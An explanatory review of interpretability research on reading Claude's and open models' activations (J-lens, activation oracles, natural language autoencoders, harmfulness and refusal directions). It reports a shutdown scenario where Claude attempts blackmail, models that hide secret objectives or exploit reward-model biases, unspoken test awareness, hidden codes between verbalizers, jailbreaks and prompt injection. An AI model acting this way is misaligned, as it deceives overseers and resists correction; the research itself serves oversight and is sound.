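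They also built directions for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways. Swapping the J-space part of these directions changed the answer in 61% of 90 problems. Swapping the remaining part changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. The concept is therefore also encoded in usable form outside the J-space, though most of that encoding's effect on this reasoning passes through the J-space.

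Some concepts transfer much better than others. If Claude has a single working representation of France, swapping "France" for "China" should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than those of the number words.

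The lens can also reveal judgements that Claude does not state. In one test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. Claude ignored them and described invented research progress instead. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Claude was reading the results, which suggests that Claude suspected a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Nanda found this impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation.

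He is less convinced by a similar experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 discovers that it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" ablated, Claude called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. But the ablation may just have stopped Claude from writing those words in its reasoning, and that alone would change its decision. The two-step problems are better evidence about concepts Claude doesn't write down, because it answers them without writing anything first.

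### What bypasses the J-space

Claude also uses a lot of information without depending on these directions. The researchers gave Claude four kinds of task with each of eight passages in various languages, including the Spanish passage that Claude continued in Spanish despite the swap to French. In every case, they swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language at the tokens of the question.

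After the swap, Claude answered as if the passage were in French on essentially every trial of two kinds of task, naming the language and working something out from it. Asked for a famous author in the language of the Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered "franc" instead of "peseta". The swap hardly affected the other two kinds of task, continuing the passage and noticing a French sentence in the middle of it. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four, so a concept's presence in the J-space does not mean that the task depends on it.

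The result shows that the representation at the question does not govern the Spanish continuation. It does not rule out a contribution from something in the J-space at the passage's own tokens, because the researchers changed only the question and Claude could still attend to the unaltered passage.

The experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every position. In a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to keep track of the number of characters to predict where the next line will break. The researchers gave Claude such texts and either let it continue the text, asked for the length of a line, or asked for the first letter of that number. They swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The table shows one of the 11 passages.

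| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the line's length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the number's first letter | At still more positions | F | S |

Claude performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. When it was only continuing the text, its line breaks showed that it was using the count, but no numbers appeared in the readout. The failed swap in the first row adds little by itself, since swapping the directions for numbers can hardly have an effect when those directions are inactive. The evidence comes from combining these results with the fact that the same swap works once Claude has to talk about the count.

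Grammar behaves in much the same way. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions as Claude read the same passage. The researchers also trained probes for properties such as tense and removed the J-space part from each probe. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the list of words in the readout. When they told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the readout, but the probe's score barely moved.

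To see how much Claude can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing those for words Claude was about to say. Claude could still judge sentiment, recognise grammatical sentences and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the two-step problems fell to nearly zero. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

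Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible, but they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. The lens may also create part of this division. Ostrow and colleagues point out that averaging over later positions favours properties that change slowly, such as a document's topic, over ones that change from word to word, such as the type of word. Grammatical information would then be missing from the J-space partly because the method filters it out.

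### Not in words now, or never

The second row of the table shows that Claude can put the line count into words when asked. The count was absent from the readout because nobody had asked for it. A concept's absence from the J-space during a task shows only that it is not ready to be put into words at that moment, not that the model is unable to state it.

To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to ask the model about a concept and find that the concept still stays out of the J-space, even though an intervention shows that the model is using it. Claude answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the experiments contain no clear example. The washing-machine model at its early stage is closer to one, since Atkinson and colleagues asked it for the weights and got poor answers. Someone who only watched the models at work could not tell the two cases apart, because in both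 a concept influences behaviour without appearing in words.

Even for the count, the argument has another gap. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count as moving into the J-space on demand, but Claude could instead be counting a second time, by a separate route, when someone asks. Claude does something similar with addition, where its explanation comes from a different computation than its answer. To test this, one could alter the count that governs line breaks, outside the J-space, and check whether the number Claude reports also changes. If it did not, Claude would be able to state a line's length without access to the representation it uses for wrapping.

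The second possibility is more troublesome for recovering the implicit standards behind a model's judgements. A model asked for its criteria might load sensible words into the J-space and reason with them from then on, while its ordinary judgements still depended on something else.

### Concepts that one word cannot name

A concept can also be missing from the readout because the vocabulary has no token for it. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, which the reader has to connect. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". A concept with no established name, like those Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero, would at best appear as many loosely related words.

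Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including those that span several tokens. For each word, a model writes passages that would naturally continue with it, and the word's direction comes from the average activation at the end of those passages. Replacing the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But someone must still choose the words beforehand, and the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with a second model trained to propose whole phrases, which takes much more compute.

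Even with a perfect vocabulary, the readout would still be only a list. A researcher who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" learns which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. Some readouts also make no sense to anyone, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether these are noise or real concepts that people fail to recognise. The same uncertainty applies to SAE features without a good name.

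The vectors are also noisy, which Nanda expects to matter more for interventions than for reading. An imprecise direction can still rank the right word near the top, but ablating it removes only part of the concept, and steering along it adds the error as well as the concept. He considers the lens as useful as SAEs for suggesting hypotheses, and easier to build, but not reliable enough to confirm those hypotheses. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs for the same use.

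### Is it a workspace?

*A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) takes its name from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace of limited capacity makes it available to all of them. The paper compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. This comparison matters for recovering concepts mainly because it predicts that the concepts a model can report are also the ones it reasons with.

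The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, wrote one of the invited reviews, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see several close parallels with the human workspace, along with differences such as Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. They objected that Gurnee and colleagues' early draft had not demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. The team responded by feeding Claude mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, and from about layer 38 it settled on one country or the other.

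Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, given that people can hold only three or four items in mind. Further tests suggest that the number of separate ideas is much smaller. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any point contained only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared early on, including animals that Claude had not yet reached. The lens was evidently picking up the category and showing it as many different animal words.

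A third review, from Patrick Butlin and colleagues at the research groups Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities, divides the claim into three. The weakest is that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that the stream has the structure the theory describes. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence strong for the first and inconclusive for the second. They also expect the J-space to be only a rough approximation of the representations the model uses. For example, "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" have separate lens vectors, but the model may well have a single concept for all three. It may well also have a concept for sheepdogs that no lens vector matches.

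The harshest criticism came from outside the invited group. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* compares the study to Anthropic's earlier work on introspection, for which less human-like explanations fit the data better. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter that summarises Erik Hoel's critique, lists three more specific objections: the logit lens already reveals much of the same structure, the researchers drew the boundaries between groups of layers after seeing the data, and open models show no clear division into three groups. Gurnee and colleagues concede the first two. All three count against calling the J-space a workspace, but they do little to undermine the swap experiments, whose results don't depend on what the layers are called.

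### Open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model reported. The tests on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is weaker than Claude.

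On the two-step problems, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This matters because the timing of the two swaps was the main evidence that Claude goes through the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the problems were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Until someone repeats the test with harder problems, the finding about intermediate steps is supported only by results from Anthropic's models.

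The team also noticed, without looking for it, that Chinese phrases meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the readout when a text was ambiguous. Qwen's vocabulary contains these phrases as single tokens. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Steering against them made the model more likely to miss puns. For example, it took the remark that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat as a comment on nutrition. Ablating the phrases had little effect, and there are few examples, so the evidence is promising but tentative. It suggests that the choice of vocabulary determines which concepts a lens can reveal, since no single English token would have expressed this one.

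*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) applied the lens to Minerva-7B, an open model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, plus some code. When a question assumed something false while asking about something else, Minerva answered as if it were true for 18 of 25 facts. In 25 cases where the model gave the false answer although the true one was in the readout, ablating the lens direction of the false word restored the true answer 11 times. Ablating a random direction never did, nor did ablating the direction of a linear probe that could tell true from false with 77% accuracy.

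The paper presents this as proof that a readable concept need not control what a model says. But the comparison is uneven, because the lens direction was for the specific word Minerva was about to get wrong, while the probe's direction stood for truth in general. Removing a general sense of truth is unlikely to make a model more truthful. Directions taken straight from the output matrix, without a Jacobian, also worked, so the result supports intervening on directions for words more than it supports the J-lens in particular.

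Other methods may be able to identify concepts outside the J-space, even when the model itself does not report them. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes injecting one concept inside the J-space and another outside it. The model named only the first, while a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in text, named both. Viswanath also found that concepts became gradually easier to report as more of the J-space was left intact, with no sharp boundary. These results are informal and come from artificially injected concepts.

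## Models trained to describe activations in words

The J-lens returns single words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Researchers have also tried giving an activation to a second language model and having it describe the contents in full sentences. This second model is called an activation verbalizer, and the model that produced the activation is called the target. A verbalizer's descriptions are easier to use than lists of features but harder to check, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything.

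### Patching and question answering

The simplest method needs no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. Researchers run the target model on a text and record the activation at the last token. They then insert that activation into a second copy of the model as it reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the second copy completes the sentence. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes was right only 38% of the time, even though they inserted the activation at every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them.

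LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's activations. Researchers instruct the target to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. Because they wrote the instruction, they know the right answers to training questions such as what tone the assistant takes.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and the task of predicting the words just before or after an activation. They call the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target's activations at the placeholders:

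h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the activation from the target. The formula scales v to the length of h and adds it to h. If h is (6, 8) and v is (0, 50), v becomes (0, 10) and the result is (6, 18).

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets, including Cywiński and colleagues' model that denies knowing the user's gender. Other models give hints about a secret word but never say it, as in the game Taboo. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that follow coded instructions without admitting it, an oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, which did not have these secrets.

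The LessWrong post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports much poorer results on other tasks. About half of 77 answers were vague or generic. In one test, the target worked on problems that either gave all the necessary facts or left some out, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers gave the oracle activations from phrases that were identical in both versions, such as "No, because it's a", and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. However, when the researchers steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the text showed any change. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data only modestly reduces vagueness and made-up details.

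### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle might also answer from the question alone, for example by saying yes when asked whether a model represents its user as Russian, without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no questions. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that its intermediate code is English text. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the text must have carried information about it.

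Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map, plus a constant, converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises

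L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the variance explained, which is

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each has a squared error of 0.18, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Always returning the mean would score 0.

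An untrained copy writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads the beginnings of many texts and lists, for each one, the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target's activation at the point where the text stops, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the target represents.

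The rest of the training uses new activations and no summaries. The verbalizer describes each activation, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For three Claude models, this training raised the fraction of variance explained to 0.6–0.8.

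The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

### Editing a description and tracing a fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

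The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made Claude more likely to say it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captures what Claude believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the added vector might work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that this part of the activation affects Claude's choice, but not that it represents a belief.

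The descriptions also helped the team find a fault in Claude's training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude started its answer, and often before the message gave any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

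They might have found the cause without the descriptions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its top five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 listed the true cause among its first three guesses all ten times, and Opus 4.5 did so six times.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model detects that it is a test, and its responses may not show this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the activations at 50 random positions in each of Claude's responses and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses counted as aware in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although none of them mentioned a suspicion of being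 tested. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

These rates don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test, since reading more positions would raise them. But they changed as the researchers expected. The rates fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, rose when they steered Claude towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered it away.

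Šekrst and Geld object that the activations may encode only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. This is a good objection to the experiment with realistic prompts, because rewriting a prompt changes both how artificial it looks and how it is formatted. The objection is weaker against the steering experiment, whose vector came from comparing similar prompts with and without a statement that a test was under way. However, the researchers added that idea themselves, so the experiment shows that the verbalizer can detect it but not that Claude had it beforehand.

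### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers can check a verbalizer more directly when they have put the hidden information into the model themselves. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

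Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. When the autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

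This result is hard to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained the invented study. An auditor who has the model can use such a copy, and the descriptions did help. But the verbalizer may have recognised a chocolate recipe and recalled the study from its own training, even if the activation did not encode the study.

### False details

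The descriptions are often wrong about specifics. In the couplet experiment, the verbalizer quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims "at a substantial rate", and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims were true more often when they were about a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they reappeared at several nearby positions. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and look for confirmation by other methods. Their checks covered only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model was thinking may be just as unreliable and are much harder to check.

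The loss does little to discourage false details. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation whichever Korean king a description names, naming the wrong king barely changes the loss. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies one book but gives little information about its contents.

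Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much this matters in an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. He replaced specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of 1,517 such changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstructions held up when he paraphrased the descriptions and collapsed when he masked the content words, so they seem to depend on the gist of a description and very little on its details.

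Dingeto also trained autoencoders on small artificial worlds where he knew what each text contained. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which a false claim carried information, as if both models had learned to use "mirror" for "lamp". A separately trained reconstructor could not use these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden messages in their own descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling them and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but a code based on a false claim could survive translation, so a separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

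In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded true claims during a short final stage of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

### The activation, the input or the verbalizer's own knowledge

A correct description may still reveal nothing about how the target model works. Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting the target's internal states but not by prompting it. They point out that a verbalizer might instead recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text, or rely on what it learned in its own training.

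They first repeated an evaluation from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the input text and the question, but no activation, to an ordinary copy of the model.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage, so this evaluation can't show that a verbalizer gets any information from them beyond what is in the input. Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the questions. Verbalizers could therefore work by recovering the input and answering from it, though this result doesn't prove that they do.

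To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers taught the target facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. When the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. It fell to zero when they invented the countries and foods too, although the target had learned the facts.

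They also tried the reverse, teaching invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27% accuracy across the six kinds of fact, about the same as the 24% it averaged in a similar test where both models had learned the facts. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both figures, because there were few possible answers. But since the verbalizer did about equally well whether or not the target had learned the facts, it was evidently not reading them from the target.

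Later verbalizers have done better on some of these controls. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained model. Their oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. These oracles had never learned the facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

The original evaluations of autoencoders don't rule out the input text as the source of the information in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their standard tests. Bazzani and Mossing devised a harder test, in which Qwen3-8B had to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when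 it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

This is good evidence that a verbalizer can find something the target encodes but does not report. It isn't conclusive, because training might have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at guessing such things from text fragments it recovers from the activation.

The Taboo models provide a control for the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the verbalizers never learned the secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to copies of their target models that had since learned to conceal a word. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbalizer might still guess a word like "moon" from the hints the models give. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and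 colleagues, 2026) instead had a verbalizer describe the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and those of the original model, which should remove most of what comes from the text. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

### From what is present to what matters

A planted secret is unusually easy to spot because it appears in the descriptions but nowhere in the prompt. Most behaviour has a cause in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give the example of a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

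They collected more than a thousand such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Claude did no better with access to activation oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Verbalizers, like probes, are therefore better at finding the information a network encodes than at identifying which of that information it uses.

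### What a description leaves out

A description can contain only what the verbalizer can express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. A chess concept with no name, like those in AlphaZero, would pose the same problem.

The descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations and miss the rest. Some of the missing information could probably be put into words with longer descriptions or more training, so the missing share doesn't measure how much words are unable to express. The share of variance is also a poor guide to importance, as the J-space experiments showed.

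The part of the activation that the autoencoder does reconstruct may also include concepts missing from the description. The reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, so if the description quotes the input, the reconstructor can compute the same concepts again from the quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, the reconstructions kept improving but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method the model had used to solve a maths problem.

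## How language models represent harmful content

Whether a language model declines a request does not necessarily show whether it represents the request as harmful. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question resembles others it learned to decline.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted a chat model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones, and found that adding the resulting direction makes the model refuse harmless instructions. Because chat models usually refuse harmful instructions and follow harmless ones, a direction computed from typical examples could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Other researchers often assumed that this refusal direction also represents harmfulness.

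### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at cases where the model makes a mistake. They also compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because the chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. At both positions, the model has read the entire instruction.

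Researchers built one cluster of activations from harmful instructions that a language model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for instructions the model had wrongly accepted or refused.

| Type of mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
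| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last token of the instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they group by what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the instruction's last token.

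The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the first position, while the refusal direction comes from the second position. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

The angle between the two directions depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most similar around layer 12 and move apart in the late layers. The study found both directions in five model families. According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the harm signal in the same Llama model is close to zero until about layer 8, then rises steadily on harmful prompts but shows no consistent trend on harmless ones. That study read the last token of each prompt, so its signal may also include some refusal.

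Reading harm from only the last token of an instruction has a drawback, because the activation there also encodes the token itself, which is whatever word or punctuation mark the user ended with. Researchers comparing harmful and harmless instructions should therefore check that the two sets end in similar ways.

### The reply-inversion test

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this experiment can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the model judges a request instead of carrying it out. They show the model a user's request, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request is then "No", a word that normally goes with a refusal.

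| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

Two experiments give convincing evidence that the harmfulness direction makes the model represent a request as harmful. In one, adding the direction made the model decline ordinary requests, which would not happen if the direction only encouraged words of agreement. In the other, adding it did not make "No" more likely, as it would have if the direction only encouraged words of refusal.

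The refusal direction is harder to interpret because it may push the model towards "No" whatever the request. The second row shows that it produces "No" even for a harmful request. If so, the model's unchanged "No" for a harmless request is weak evidence for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that its judgement has not changed. The test shows that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal direction, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged.

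A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on LessWrong raised a related problem with a graph that plots a "refusal rate". The reader asked whether this was just the share of "No" answers, and the researchers confirmed that it was. The reader objected that a model that answers "No" has still answered the question, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work at a shallow level by producing words associated with refusal. They left open whether models have a more general concept of declining. They expect mixed results without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining.

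Researchers often count refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot", but a model can use these phrases without having judged anything harmful.

### When the judgement and the refusal come apart

Zhao and colleagues found that finetuning a model to accept harmful instructions has minimal impact on its internal judgement of harmfulness. The model's behaviour changes, but its activations at the end of a harmful instruction still resemble those for other harmful instructions. The researchers call this judgement a "belief", meaning only which cluster an activation is closer to.

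The same separation appears in some jailbreaks, where the refusal signal is weak but the harm signal remains strong. Chua and colleagues found other cases in which the harm signal is also weak while the model processes the request. When they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answer, the harm signal reappeared, though only moderately in one group of cases. The model may just be detecting harm in the text it has already written, as it would in text it didn't write. In late layers, the harm direction computed from answers is similar to the one computed from requests, so the model probably uses much the same representation for both.

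Chua and colleagues used this to make models safer by training them so that both directions are active on harmful requests and neither is active on harmless ones, at the prompt and during the answer. After this training, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded less than a quarter as often on average. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the directions may not account for all of the reduction.

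Results from one model may not apply even to another trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small base models and measured how often each model then failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. Using different data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. So the same safety training produces somewhat different patterns of refusal, depending on random differences in the base model. The study measured refusals, however, and the underlying judgements of harm could be more alike.

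### One harmfulness direction or many

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem to have found the opposite. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, and the probes lay close to a single direction in nearly every layer.

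To measure this, they computed the effective rank of the probes' weight vectors. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, finds the direction that accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the amounts that these directions account for, the effective rank K is the smallest m for which

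(σ₁² + … + σₘ²)/(σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ.

Shah and colleagues set τ to 0.95, and K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so one direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of all 55 vectors in those layers.

Both findings can hold. Suppose the directions for fraud and hate speech are (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first coordinate accounts for 50 of the total squared length of 52, or 96%, so the effective rank is 1. Yet the directions are about 23 degrees apart, and the second coordinate distinguishes them perfectly. Researchers will therefore conclude that the directions vary by category if they compare them, but that they share a single direction if they compute the effective rank.

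The 55 probes might also agree because they were all trained with the same ten harmless prompts, which Shah and colleagues took from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each probe was trained to separate these from only ten harmful prompts. If the harmful prompts differ from the Alpaca prompts in style as well as content, every probe will learn the difference in style too. In the example, the first number could represent the style of the question rather than harm.

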